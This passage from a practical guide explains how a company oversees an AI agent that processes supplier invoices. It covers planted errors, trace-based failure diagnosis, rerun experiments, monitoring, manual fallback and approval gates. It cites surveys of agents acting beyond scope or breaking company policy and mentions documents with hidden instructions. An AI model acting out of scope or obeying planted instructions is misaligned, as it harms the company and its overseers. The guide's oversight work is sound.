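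The reviewer then opens the entry in the accounting system and compares it with a record the agent could not have changed, such as the delivery note for goods or the equipment register for repairs. The agent's own report doesn't count, as the pizza order showed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested such look-ups with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs containing planted errors. The AI caught none of the errors without look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. These percentages don't apply to people, who may notice some errors from experience alone. But anyone who doesn't check the source will miss a wrong figure that looks plausible. If there is time for only one look-up, the reviewer should choose whichever record is most likely to contradict the agent.

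At the end of each day, someone compares the number and total value of the invoices in the mailbox with the entries in the accounting system. At the end of the month, they do the same with suppliers' statements. These checks find skipped and duplicate invoices but not wrong account codes, because a $4,800 repair adds the same amount to the total whichever account it is in.

A reviewer who looks only at the agent's output can't see what it left out. Auditors find omissions by starting from documents outside the accounts and searching for the matching entries. The lead can pick ten delivery notes a week and check that each one has led to an invoice or an open query. The lead can also list in advance what a normal month contains, such as the rent, the electricity bill and about fifteen invoices on hold. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to know what the agent had searched for and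 failed to find. The invoice agent already has instructions to leave the account code blank when it can't identify a machine, so a month without any blanks is suspicious.

Approved invoices also need rechecking. In the example, the reviewer approves 188 of the 200 invoices, and six of those are wrong. A colleague who rechecks 20 of the 188 at random each month, without seeing the reviewer's notes, has about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the six. Over six months, the chance of finding at least one error is about 98%. This sample is separate from the random checks of invoices that nobody reviewed.

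Finally, planted errors can measure how much a human reviewer misses, as they do for an AI grader. Each month, the financial controller picks ten invoices that the agent handled correctly and changes one detail in each entry before the reviewer sees it. The changes should resemble the agent's real mistakes, such as a repair coded as equipment or a quantity that doesn't match the delivery note. The controller keeps a list of the changes and restores the correct entries before the two-day hold on payments ends.

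Suppose that after three months the reviewer has caught 20 of the 30 planted errors, a catch rate of 67%. The lead can then estimate how many real errors there were:

real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ catch rate

If the reviewer finds 12 real errors in a month, the estimated total is 12 ÷ 0.67, or 18, so the reviewer missed about six. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 30 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 47% to 83%, which puts the total between about 15 and 25. The true number may be higher if the planted errors are easier to spot than the agent's own.

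Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making a machine fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Ten planted errors would raise the apparent error rate on the 200 invoices from 9% to 14%. The lead should tell reviewers that the list contains planted errors and afterwards show them which ones were planted, so that they aren't misled about the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, but add that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to score well on them. They suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. The company should keep the results out of performance reviews. The lead can also learn from the types of error a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches every wrong quantity but misses most of the wrong account codes, the lead can put the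 equipment register next to the invoice on the review screen.

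## Finding the cause of a failure and keeping it from returning

A reviewer can correct a wrong entry in a minute, but the agent may repeat the mistake until someone finds the cause. The main evidence is the trace, which is a good record of what the agent did but often doesn't show why.

### What a trace shows and leaves out

A full trace contains the agent's instructions, the documents it opened, its requests to tools, what the tools returned, and its output at each step. Many logs contain only the outputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers could not reliably locate the cause from such logs in at least 21% of 184 failures. Given the full trace for each of a new set of 220 failures, an AI model identified the exact step that went wrong in 30% of them. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it did so in 17%.

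If a log shows only that the invoice agent approved payment for 100 boxes, the lead cannot tell whether the agent misread the delivery note or the note listed 100 at the time and a warehouse clerk has since corrected it. Before relying on traces, the lead should check that each trace keeps a copy of what the agent read, because a link to a record shows only the current version.

An agent's explanation of its mistake is only a guess, but it can be useful if it leads to a test. For example, an agent might say that it paid twice because it mistook a credit note for a second invoice. If that is right, the double payments should stop when the credit note is removed from the file.

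*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript can never separate a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. It proposes restoring the agent to the same saved state and rerunning it with only the suspected cause changed. The paper has good reason for caution, because missing or poor checks also appear frequently in successful runs. An agent that paid the wrong amount without opening the delivery note may also skip the note on most invoices it gets right. The lead should therefore compare the failed trace with a few successful ones for similar invoices.

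### How well people and AI locate the cause

Finding the cause of an agent system's failure is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved the correct table, but a second made the decisive error when it overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing the lists, so the final answer was five films instead of six.

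Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts needed 84 hours to label the failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, AI identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the exact step in 14.2%.

Two other projects from 2025 studied failures more broadly. TRAIL consists of 148 human-annotated traces, and *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers 1,642 traces, according to *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The second project is best known for its list of 14 types of failure. The list helps people describe what went wrong, but the same type of failure can have several causes.

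Results have improved a lot since then. Zhao and colleagues tested newer models on 126 of the Who&When failures, leaving out the long ones. GPT-5.5 named the decisive step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated runs. Methods built for the task do better on some collections than on others. The table gives results for two of these methods, DeFA (Deng and colleagues) and the one presented in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

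| Failures | Method | Exact step found | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 natural failures, mostly short runs | ReCast | 45.4% | 16.4% |
| 58 natural failures, mostly long runs | ReCast | 33.3% | 5.8% |
| 1,251 runs with a planted error | ReCast | 91.4% | 25.7% |
| 184 natural failures | DeFA | 52.7% | not reported |
| 300 runs with a planted error | DeFA | 80.3% | not reported |

The high scores all come from runs in which researchers had planted an error. ReCast had trained on similar runs, which helps explain its 91.4%, but DeFA also did far better on planted errors without such training. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out planted errors in single-agent runs because attribution there is "nearly saturated". A company's own failures occur naturally, so the lower figures are the better guide. An AI model that reads the trace can suggest where to look first, but the lead should expect it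 to pick the wrong step about half the time.

The studies closest to the lead's situation concern low-code platforms, where people build agents mostly by connecting boxes on a screen. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 307 failures on two of these platforms, Dify and Coze. In 32% of the failures, the cause was in a different box from the one where the problem became visible, so someone who edited only the box with the wrong result would miss it. The most common causes were the model's limited knowledge or reasoning and poorly written prompts.

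### Why reruns are better evidence than reading

Ma and colleagues also tested suspected causes. Their software replaced a suspect step's output with a corrected one, reran the rest of the process, and checked whether the failure disappeared. This raised the share of causes the software located correctly from 46.3% to 65.8%.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this kind of experiment to score AI models. The researchers simulated the back office of an online shop, where one task was to calculate compensation for late deliveries under the current policy, minus earlier refunds. Thirteen models each studied 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The researchers restored the exact state before the original action, substituted the proposed one and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also repeated the original action five times from the same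 state, because the agent might succeed on a second try without help.

The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. The researchers also let five models watch runs as they happened and replace one action before an irreversible step such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest at preventing them. A company should therefore not choose an AI model to supervise live runs just because it explains past failures well.

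The study used only failures that recurred almost every time. Many failures don't, so a single rerun is misleading. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues reran 536 failed jobs from the beginning with the model's randomness set to zero. The same failure recurred in only 68% of reruns, and in all three reruns for 41% of the jobs. At most 6.9% of the jobs succeeded within three attempts, so most of the reruns that didn't repeat the failure must have failed in another way.

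Rerunning a job once after changing an instruction shows very little, even if the original error disappears. The agent may have avoided the error by chance, or made a different one that nobody has noticed yet.

### Bug reports and clearer error messages

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, analysed 1,268 bug reports and pieces of code from people who build agents. The program crashed in 60.6% of the cases from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 47% of those from the code-hosting site GitHub. Wrong output made up about 17% and 15%, respectively. These figures may understate how common silent errors are in offices, because developers ask for help when a program stops, while an accountant may never find out that the cost of a repair was recorded in the wrong account.

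The study also tested how well AI can diagnose a bug from a written report. The AI's labels matched a human expert's 39.4% of the time when it saw only the report, and 59.3% when it also saw the replies, including the solution. An AI assistant that has read only the lead's description of a problem is probably also guessing at the cause.

A clear explanation can also be less useful than it feels. Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, asked 103 people to repair a short Python program. Some saw Python's standard error message, some a short AI rewrite with a hint, and some a longer AI explanation. Participants found the short rewrites clearer and less demanding than the standard messages. The published results imply these repair rates:

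| Message | Less skilled | More skilled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 of 13 | 15 of 22 | 60% |
| Short AI rewrite | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 71% |
| Longer AI explanation | 5 of 12 | 19 of 21 | 73% |

The differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance, but the groups were so small that a real improvement could have gone undetected. The less skilled participants, who are most like the lead, gained little or nothing. The rewrites came from a small, older model, so a current one might do better. Even so, the lead should judge an explanation by whether the repair works.

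### A duplicate payment

Suppose the employee who releases the day's payments finds two for the same delivery of packaging. The supplier had sent an invoice for $2,300 and a credit note reducing the bill by $150 because some boxes were damaged. The agent scheduled both the full $2,300 and the reduced amount, $2,150. The rule allowing only one payment per invoice number didn't block the second payment because the agent had entered it under the credit note's number.

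The lead first stops further harm. Both payments stay on hold until a clerk cancels one and corrects the other. Staff take over all invoices from suppliers with open credit notes, and the agent continues with the rest. The lead also searches the past few months for pairs of similar payments to one supplier, since this may not be the first case. If an agent has deleted data, staff recover it before diagnosing the failure.

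Next, the lead saves the evidence before anyone changes it: the invoice, the credit note, the purchase order, the supplier's record, the trace, the agent's instructions and the name of the model. Otherwise, a clerk who tidies up the supplier's file that afternoon could remove what caused the failure.

The lead then looks for the first wrong step by working backwards through the trace from the second payment, asking at each step whether the agent's action was right given what it had seen. A person can find the error behind a wrong spreadsheet total in the same way, by following the formulas back until the inputs are right and the result is wrong. In this case the agent read both documents correctly but scheduled the full amount before it had looked for credit notes.

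More than one step may reasonably be called the cause. Zhang and colleagues would choose the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues would choose a later step if it was supposed to catch that mistake and didn't. For the lead, it is more useful to choose the step that is easier to fix reliably. It is also worth asking the clerk who knows the supplier whether both payments could be legitimate. The spreadsheet auditors similarly talked to a file's builder before recording a suspect cell as an error.

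After that, the lead sorts the possible causes. Each kind leaves a different sign and calls for a different test:

| Kind of cause | Possible sign in the trace | What to change in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent followed its instructions, which don't mention credit notes | Add one sentence about credit notes |
| Data | The supplier appears twice in the records | Merge the two records |
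| Tool | The payment system accepted the first payment but returned an error | Have an engineer repeat the request |
| Permission | The agent tried to cancel the first payment, and the system refused | Let the agent pass the case to a person |
| Model | The inputs, instructions and replies were right, but the agent chose wrongly | Try another model, or give the decision to a fixed rule |

Such a list helps with diagnosis. When Ma and colleagues gave an AI model a list of possible causes, it named the right one for 27.4% of failures, up from 9.6% without the list. When they also gave it the location of the fault, it named the right cause for 45.6%. That is still less than half, so the lead has to test the suspected cause.

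### Six failures in 20 runs

The lead suspects the credit note. To test this, the agent processes the same invoice in the trial copy of the accounting system 20 times with the credit note in the supplier's file and 20 times without it. Everything else stays the same. Someone restores the copy after each run because a payment left over from one run could affect the next.

| | Duplicate payment | Single payment | Total |
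|---|---|---|---|
| With the credit note | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Without the credit note | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A single rerun with the credit note would have looked fine 70% of the time, and three reruns in a row would all have looked fine 34% of the time.

The difference between the rows could still be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables like this one, calculates how likely that is. Suppose the credit note made no difference and the six duplicates fell at random among the 40 runs. The chance that all six would fall in the 20 runs with the credit note is the number of ways to choose 6 runs from those 20, divided by the number of ways to choose 6 from all 40:

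38,760 ÷ 3,838,380 ≈ 0.01

The usual form of the test also counts the equally unlikely opposite result, with all six in the other row. This gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. To get this value, the lead only needs to enter the four counts into a free online calculator.

The result is good evidence that the credit note triggers the fault. However, twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9%, so the agent may occasionally pay twice without a credit note. The test also covers only one invoice, so the lead should try a few from other suppliers. If the lead tested many possible causes, the credit note needs a second test with new runs, because a harmless factor can appear to cause the fault by chance.

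The credit note triggers the failure, but the lead still has to find the cause. The credit note is correct, and the lead can't ask suppliers to stop sending credit notes. The fault could lie in the instructions, which don't mention them, or in the model. The lead therefore tries one change at a time. If the lead added an instruction, merged two records and changed the model at once, a good result wouldn't show which change had worked, and one of the others might cause new errors.

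Suppose the lead adds this sentence to the instructions: "Look for credit notes before scheduling a payment, and schedule only the reduced amount." The agent then pays twice in two of 20 new runs with the credit note, down from six. The difference could easily be chance (the *p*-value is about 0.24), and even if the sentence helps, it doesn't prevent every double payment.

The lead then replaces the instruction with a fixed rule in the workflow, which sends an invoice to a clerk whenever the supplier has an open credit note. Handling 15 such invoices a month would take staff an hour and a half. The rule gives the same result each time, so the lead can test a few different cases once each instead of repeating one case 20 times. These could include a credit note that arrives after the invoice, or one that a supplier has sent only as text in an email.

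If the company prefers to rely on the instruction, it needs more evidence. With a failure rate of 30%, nine clean runs in a row would have a 4% probability of occurring by chance. But six failures in 20 runs are also compatible with a true rate as low as 12%, and at that rate it takes 24 clean runs in a row to bring the probability below 5%.

### When to call an engineer

The lead can do much of this alone, but should call an engineer if the trace lacks the inputs, a tool returns errors or contradictory replies, nobody can restore the trial copy between runs, or two changes in a row have failed to fix the problem. If money or confidential data has left the company without permission, or if a document contained hidden instructions, the lead should call an engineer and the security staff at once.

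An engineer can test more precisely by restarting the agent partway through than by rerunning it from the beginning. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility*, a vendor's documentation, describes software that saves the result of every step and can restart an agent from any completed step. The engineer can then rerun only the faulty step under its original conditions, first unchanged and then with a fix. This saves time and removes the variation from earlier steps, but some variation remains. When Luan and colleagues held the earlier steps fixed, the original failure came back in only 81% of runs.

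A good handover saves the engineer hours of searching. For the duplicate payment, the lead would send:

- the saved documents and the trace, with the date and time of the run
- the agent's instructions and the name of the model
- what the agent did, and what it should have done, to the cent
- the first wrong step, and why the lead thinks so
- the counts, here 6 of 20 with the credit note and 0 of 20 without it
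- every change anyone has tried since, with its result

The third item is the hardest for an engineer to work out alone. Someone who doesn't know what a credit note is could look at two payments of different amounts and see nothing wrong.

### Testing the repair on everything else

A repair can break something that used to work. Ma and colleagues had AI agents repair the failed workflows and then reran more than 1,000 inputs that had succeeded before.

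| What the repairing agents knew | Failures repaired | Earlier successes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the location nor the cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| The location | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| The location and the cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

Some of the new failures may be due to chance, but chance would affect all three rows alike, so it can't explain the difference between 13.9% and 2.8%. Repairing without a diagnosis fixed few failures and broke many cases that had worked.

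The lead should therefore add the packaging invoice to the test set and rerun the whole set after every repair, which software developers call regression testing. Because this fault appears in only 30% of runs, the new case has to run about ten times in each test. The lead should also add a case that the repair might break, such as an invoice from a supplier whose credit note has already been used up. If the new rule sends that invoice to a clerk too, the clerk wastes six minutes each time.

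A simple change log makes failures easier to trace. Each line records the date, what changed, who changed it, the model in use and the test result. The log should include changes outside the agent, such as a new form in the accounting system. If the number of wrong account codes doubles in the second week of September, the lead can look up what changed the week before.

### When the vendor changes the model

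Some changes come from outside the company. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems in March and June 2023 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, 2023). The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A person could still read and use the code, but a process that passed it straight to another program would have stopped working.

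Similarly, a new model that processes invoices might write an amount as "$2,300.00" where the old one wrote "2300". If the accounting system rejects the new format, staff will notice within the hour. If the system reads only the digits before the comma, it will schedule a payment of $2. The software around a model changes too. Islam and colleagues traced about one bug in seven to missing or incompatible versions of software the agent depended on.

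When a vendor announces a new model, the lead should run the whole test set on it before switching to it and keep the old results for comparison. If the new model does worse and the vendor allows a delay, the lead can use the time to adjust the instructions or have staff process the affected invoices.

Vendors may also make changes without announcing them, so the lead should run a small test every week, perhaps on 30 varied invoices that the agent has handled correctly in every earlier run. If a change makes the agent fail on one invoice in ten, it has a 96% chance of failing on at least one of the 30. The lead can then rerun that invoice several times to see whether the failure was due to chance.

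### Watching live work

Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so the lead also needs to watch live results. The easiest number to follow is how many of the agent's entries reviewers correct. In the example, the reviewer catches about 12 real errors a month, not counting planted ones. If nothing changes, the count will vary, but it will reach 20 or more in only about 2% of months. A month with 20 or more corrections is therefore a good reason to look for a cause.

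A sharp fall in corrections is also worth investigating. Five or fewer would be about as rare as 20 or more, and could mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If the reviewer still catches two-thirds of the planted errors, the agent has probably improved.

The total can hide a problem in one part of the work. If corrections on repair invoices rise from two to seven while those on all other invoices fall from ten to five, the total is still 12, so the lead should also count corrections by type of error and by supplier.

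Complaints and later corrections reveal errors that reviewers missed. Suppliers call about late or short payments, managers question charges to their budgets, and the financial controller corrects account codes at the end of the month. These should all go into one list with their invoice numbers, so that the lead can find the traces. But complaints are a biased sample, because a supplier who was overpaid by $500 is less likely to call than one who is owed $500. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the agent isn't overpaying, and the monthly check against suppliers' statements is still necessary.

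### Keeping the ability to work by hand

The company can stop a faulty agent only if staff can take over. In an average week, 240 invoices arrive, which take 24 hours to process by hand. Most invoices are due in 30 days, so the company could pause the agent for a few days without paying anyone late, as long as staff process the most urgent invoices first. Processing a month of invoices by hand would take 100 hours, and a company that has given its clerks other full-time work may not have that much staff time available.

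To process invoices manually, staff need access and current instructions as well as time. Someone may have removed their permission to code invoices and schedule payments when the agent took over. After a year of repairs, the lead's instructions to the agent may be the best description of how the company handles invoices, so the manual procedure should include the same rules.

The lead should decide in advance when to stop the agent, because waiting another day is tempting when work is piling up. The lead might decide to stop all payments immediately if one goes to a wrong bank account, but to pause only the type of invoice behind the increase if there are 20 corrections in a month. A partial stop is enough for most faults. The duplicate payment problem affected about 15 invoices a month, and staff could take those over without delaying the other 985.

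To test the plan, the lead can switch off the agent for one day each quarter and have staff process all 48 invoices, which takes about five hours. If a clerk can't open the purchase orders or doesn't know which supplier needs a phone call, the company finds out while it can still switch the agent back on.

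## What an organisation checks before it signs off

The accounts-payable lead now has limits on the agent, test results, a review policy and a plan for working without it. Someone still has to decide whether these are enough to let the agent handle live invoices. That person depends on assurance, meaning the evidence and checks an organisation relies on before it trusts a system. A successful demonstration is weak assurance because whoever gives it chooses the invoices.

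At the invented company, the financial controller signs, since the lead built the agent. The controller wants evidence at seven gates:

| Gate | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Register | An entry with the agent's purpose, accounts, connections and model |
| Owner | Signed acceptance by one person, with a deputy |
| Risk tier | The worst plausible loss, and proof that the limits on it work |
| Validation | Results on new cases from someone who didn't build the agent |
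| Run beside staff | A month of the agent's results compared with the clerks' |
| Staged release | Results from each stage before the next one starts |
| Stopping | Written conditions, and a practice shutdown that worked |

### The register and the named owner

A register lists every agent the company runs. Staff can build an agent in an afternoon without telling anyone, so the register is hard to keep complete. The controller can check for gaps by picking five running agents from the vendor's administration page and looking for them in the register. Expense claims for AI subscriptions may reveal other agents.

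Companies can borrow a checklist from banking. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of a guide for American bank examiners, lists what a bank may write down before deploying an agent. The list covers what the agent is and isn't for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do there, and when a person must review its work or suspend it.

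The owner answers for the agent's mistakes. Here the owner is the lead, with a senior clerk as deputy. Owners need the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone. If the lead leaves and nobody agrees to take over as owner, the approval should lapse.

### A risk tier based on the worst plausible outcome

A risk tier determines how much checking an agent gets before release. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, suggests that banks may classify uses by their potential consequences, how much the agent does on its own and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

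Three tiers are probably enough for most companies:

| Tier | Worst plausible outcome | Example | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Someone wastes an hour | Summarising suppliers' emails for a clerk | Register and owner |
| Middle | Errors that staff can correct, or a loss the company can absorb | Coding invoices and scheduling payments that staff release | All seven |
| High | A ruinous loss, a serious leak or harm to a person | Releasing bank transfers or rejecting job applicants | All seven, plus a specialist and a director |

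The invoice agent belongs in the middle tier only because of its limits. With a cap of $100,000 a day and someone checking every second day, the largest loss is about $200,000. A company that could not survive that loss should lower the cap or use the high tier. If a colleague later connects the agent to the bank, the agent moves to the high tier and needs new approval, even if it has never made a mistake.

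### Validation by someone who didn't build the agent

The lead wrote the instructions, chose the test cases and wants the project to succeed, so the lead's own review is not enough. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, calls the remedy "effective challenge". Objective experts examine a model critically, and they need enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get it changed. An IT engineer may be independent but not know what a credit note is, while a junior clerk knows but may not want to contradict the lead.

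Suppose an accountant from another department does the checks, with a day's help from an engineer. The accountant signs in with the agent's account and tries each prohibited action, such as changing a supplier's bank details. The accountant also relabels some of the lead's test cases without seeing the lead's answers, and picks invoices the lead has never used.

The validator rejects the lead's review policy because 1.5% of the 800 invoices it releases without review are wrong, above the controller's limit of 1%. The lead then proposes a narrower group of 500 routine invoices a month, leaving out repairs, foreign currencies, credit notes and anything above $2,000. The validator spends 20 hours checking 300 new invoices from this group and finds no errors. By the calculation used for the test set, this is evidence that the group's error rate is below about 1%.

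The validator's report should include what failed and what nobody tested. A controller who approves the agent against the validator's advice should write down why.

### Running beside staff

For one month, the agent processes all 1,000 invoices with read-only access while the clerks process the same invoices as usual. Neither has access to the other's results. Suppose the results differ on 47 invoices. The controller judges these without knowing which result came from the agent, and finds the agent wrong on 27, the clerks wrong on 18, and both results acceptable on the other two.

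A company that doesn't compare an agent with its current process doesn't know whether the agent is better or worse. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that only 39% of surveyed teams compared their agents with existing software or human work.

The comparison misses errors that the agent and the clerks share. If both got three more invoices wrong in the same way, the true totals are 30 and 21, and the three are hidden among the 953 matching results. Rechecking 50 of those at random has a 15% chance of finding at least one, and an even chance requires rechecking about 200. Shared errors are likely where both followed the same wrong precedent, so the controller should also recheck invoices from suppliers whose past entries needed correction.

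One month also leaves out events such as the year-end close. Staff can keep handling those until the agent has processed a set of them in the trial copy.

### Release in stages

The agent has read-only access during the month it works alongside staff, so that month can't show whether it would pay an invoice twice if the confirmation of a payment request were lost. The first live stage tests this. The agent schedules payments for 100 randomly chosen invoices, and staff review every one. A fault that affects 5% of invoices is almost certain to appear in this sample, but one that affects 0.5% has only a 39% chance of appearing.

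In the second stage, the agent handles a full month's invoices and staff still review all of them, which takes 67 hours. In the third, staff stop reviewing the 500 routine invoices and spend 33 hours a month reviewing the other 500. If the routine group contains at most five of the agent's 30 errors and reviewers catch two-thirds of the rest, between 10 and 13 errors remain each month, compared with 21 when the clerks worked alone. That is a reasonable case for signing off, provided the separate limits on large payments also hold.

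The controller signs off on each stage separately. If nobody signs, the agent stays at its current stage, so it cannot advance just because staff were too busy to review it. Pan and colleagues report similar caution among the teams they interviewed. These teams often released agents to their own employees first, and one let its agent write bug reports for engineers but gave it no way to change the live system.

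The controller also signs off on the stopping conditions before release, while the clerks still do the work and a pause would cause little disruption. The approval should expire after a year, or earlier if the model, the tools or the kinds of invoice change.

### What a small firm can do

A firm with one bookkeeper and 100 invoices a month has no validation team, but it needs less evidence because reviewing every invoice takes less than seven hours a month. If it does so, it doesn't have to prove that any group of invoices is safe to release without review. That proof would take at least three months, because it requires 299 labels and the firm can collect only 100 a month.

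The outside accountant who prepares the firm's annual accounts can act as validator for half a day. That is enough time to try the prohibited actions, check thirty difficult invoices and ask what happens when the bookkeeper is ill. Although the Federal Reserve's guidance was written mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, it supports this approach because it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how departments are organised.

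The owner releases the payments and reads the bank statement. If the firm cannot manage even this, it can restrict the agent to preparing entries that the bookkeeper accepts one at a time. This saves less time, but the worst outcome is a wrong draft.

### What companies report doing

Pan and colleagues ran a 47-question online survey from July to October 2025. They recruited people who build agents, mainly through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and professional networks. They received 306 responses and analysed 86 about agents in use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. Several of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and companies including Amazon, Google and SAP supported the study with gifts.

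Only 31 people answered the optional question about evaluation methods, which let them choose more than one. Of these, 74% chose human checking, in which experts, operators or end users validate the outputs, 52% chose an AI judge, and 42% chose fixed rules. Because people could choose several methods, their answers don't show which one matters most, although the paper's summary describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation. With only 31 answers, the true share using human checking could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%.

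Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no set of test cases with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. Sixteen used predefined workflows instead of letting the agent plan freely. All 20 were engineering teams that had put an agent into use, so companies where office staff build agents probably test less.

BSI, the British standards body, published *The cost of AI failure* in October 2026. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) restates two of its results, that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and that 38% have an AI governance programme. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, adds that fewer than half have a formal process for managing incidents. *Human by Design* doesn't describe the sample or define a failure, so the 75% could cover anything from a wrong answer to a data breach.

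The results suggest progress. BSI's 2025 research included two polls of more than 850 senior leaders, according to BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). It found that 29% had a process for managing AI incidents, the AI, Data & Analytics Network reports. The comparison is only rough unless BSI asked similar people the same question. BSI also sells certification to an AI management standard, according to ITWeb's *Businesses ‘sleepwalking’ into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness*, so it benefits if companies worry about governance.

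The British figures come from a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, which the software company Dataiku commissioned. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 53% of those in Britain had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. Only 49% of the British respondents could provide an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said detecting a malicious AI would take more than 24 hours.

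If the countries had equal samples, about 86 people answered in Britain, which gives the 53% a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap with the other countries is probably real, but its cause is unclear. British companies may have more violations, or their managers may notice or admit more of them. The phrase "went rogue" comes from a headline, and an agent that ignores an obscure rule in a manual has also broken policy.

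Estimates of how often agents fail depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. Dataiku's figure is 31%, but it counts only violations that affected the business or customers.

There is less evidence on what companies check before approval. Dataiku (2025) reports that only 19% of data leaders always require agents to "show their work" before approval, though 52% had delayed or blocked an agent because they could not explain its decisions. Companies also seem poorly prepared for failures. The professional association ISACA found that 71% of organisations had never run an exercise for an AI incident (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). A lead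 who switched the invoice agent off for a day each quarter would be doing more to prepare than most of these organisations.

An organisation may change nothing even after an AI incident reaches its senior leaders. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their senior leadership in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy in response.

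### American bank guidance

Banks have validated statistical models for decades, so other companies often look to the rules banks follow. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance recommends an inventory of models, validation before first use, continued monitoring and checks on vendors' products, though regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to KPMG, they plan to ask the public for information on AI models, including agents.

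The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4, partly fills the gap. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence"; the term doesn't refer to systems smarter than people. The document groups 16 topics under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It is a guide for examiners, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves by it (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group gave them a similar set of questions and risk tiers in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

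An American bank can therefore expect an examiner to ask about its agents, although neither federal document sets a standard that an agent must meet. The lead's company isn't a bank, but it can use both documents as free checklists.

### The EU AI Act, Singapore and NIST

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties on human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

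These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness.

Paying company invoices is not on that list. Using the agent's records to rate the clerks' performance could be, if the lead started doing that, because the list includes systems that evaluate workers. Compliance also wouldn't prove that the oversight works, since a trained reviewer with full authority could still miss a third of the errors.

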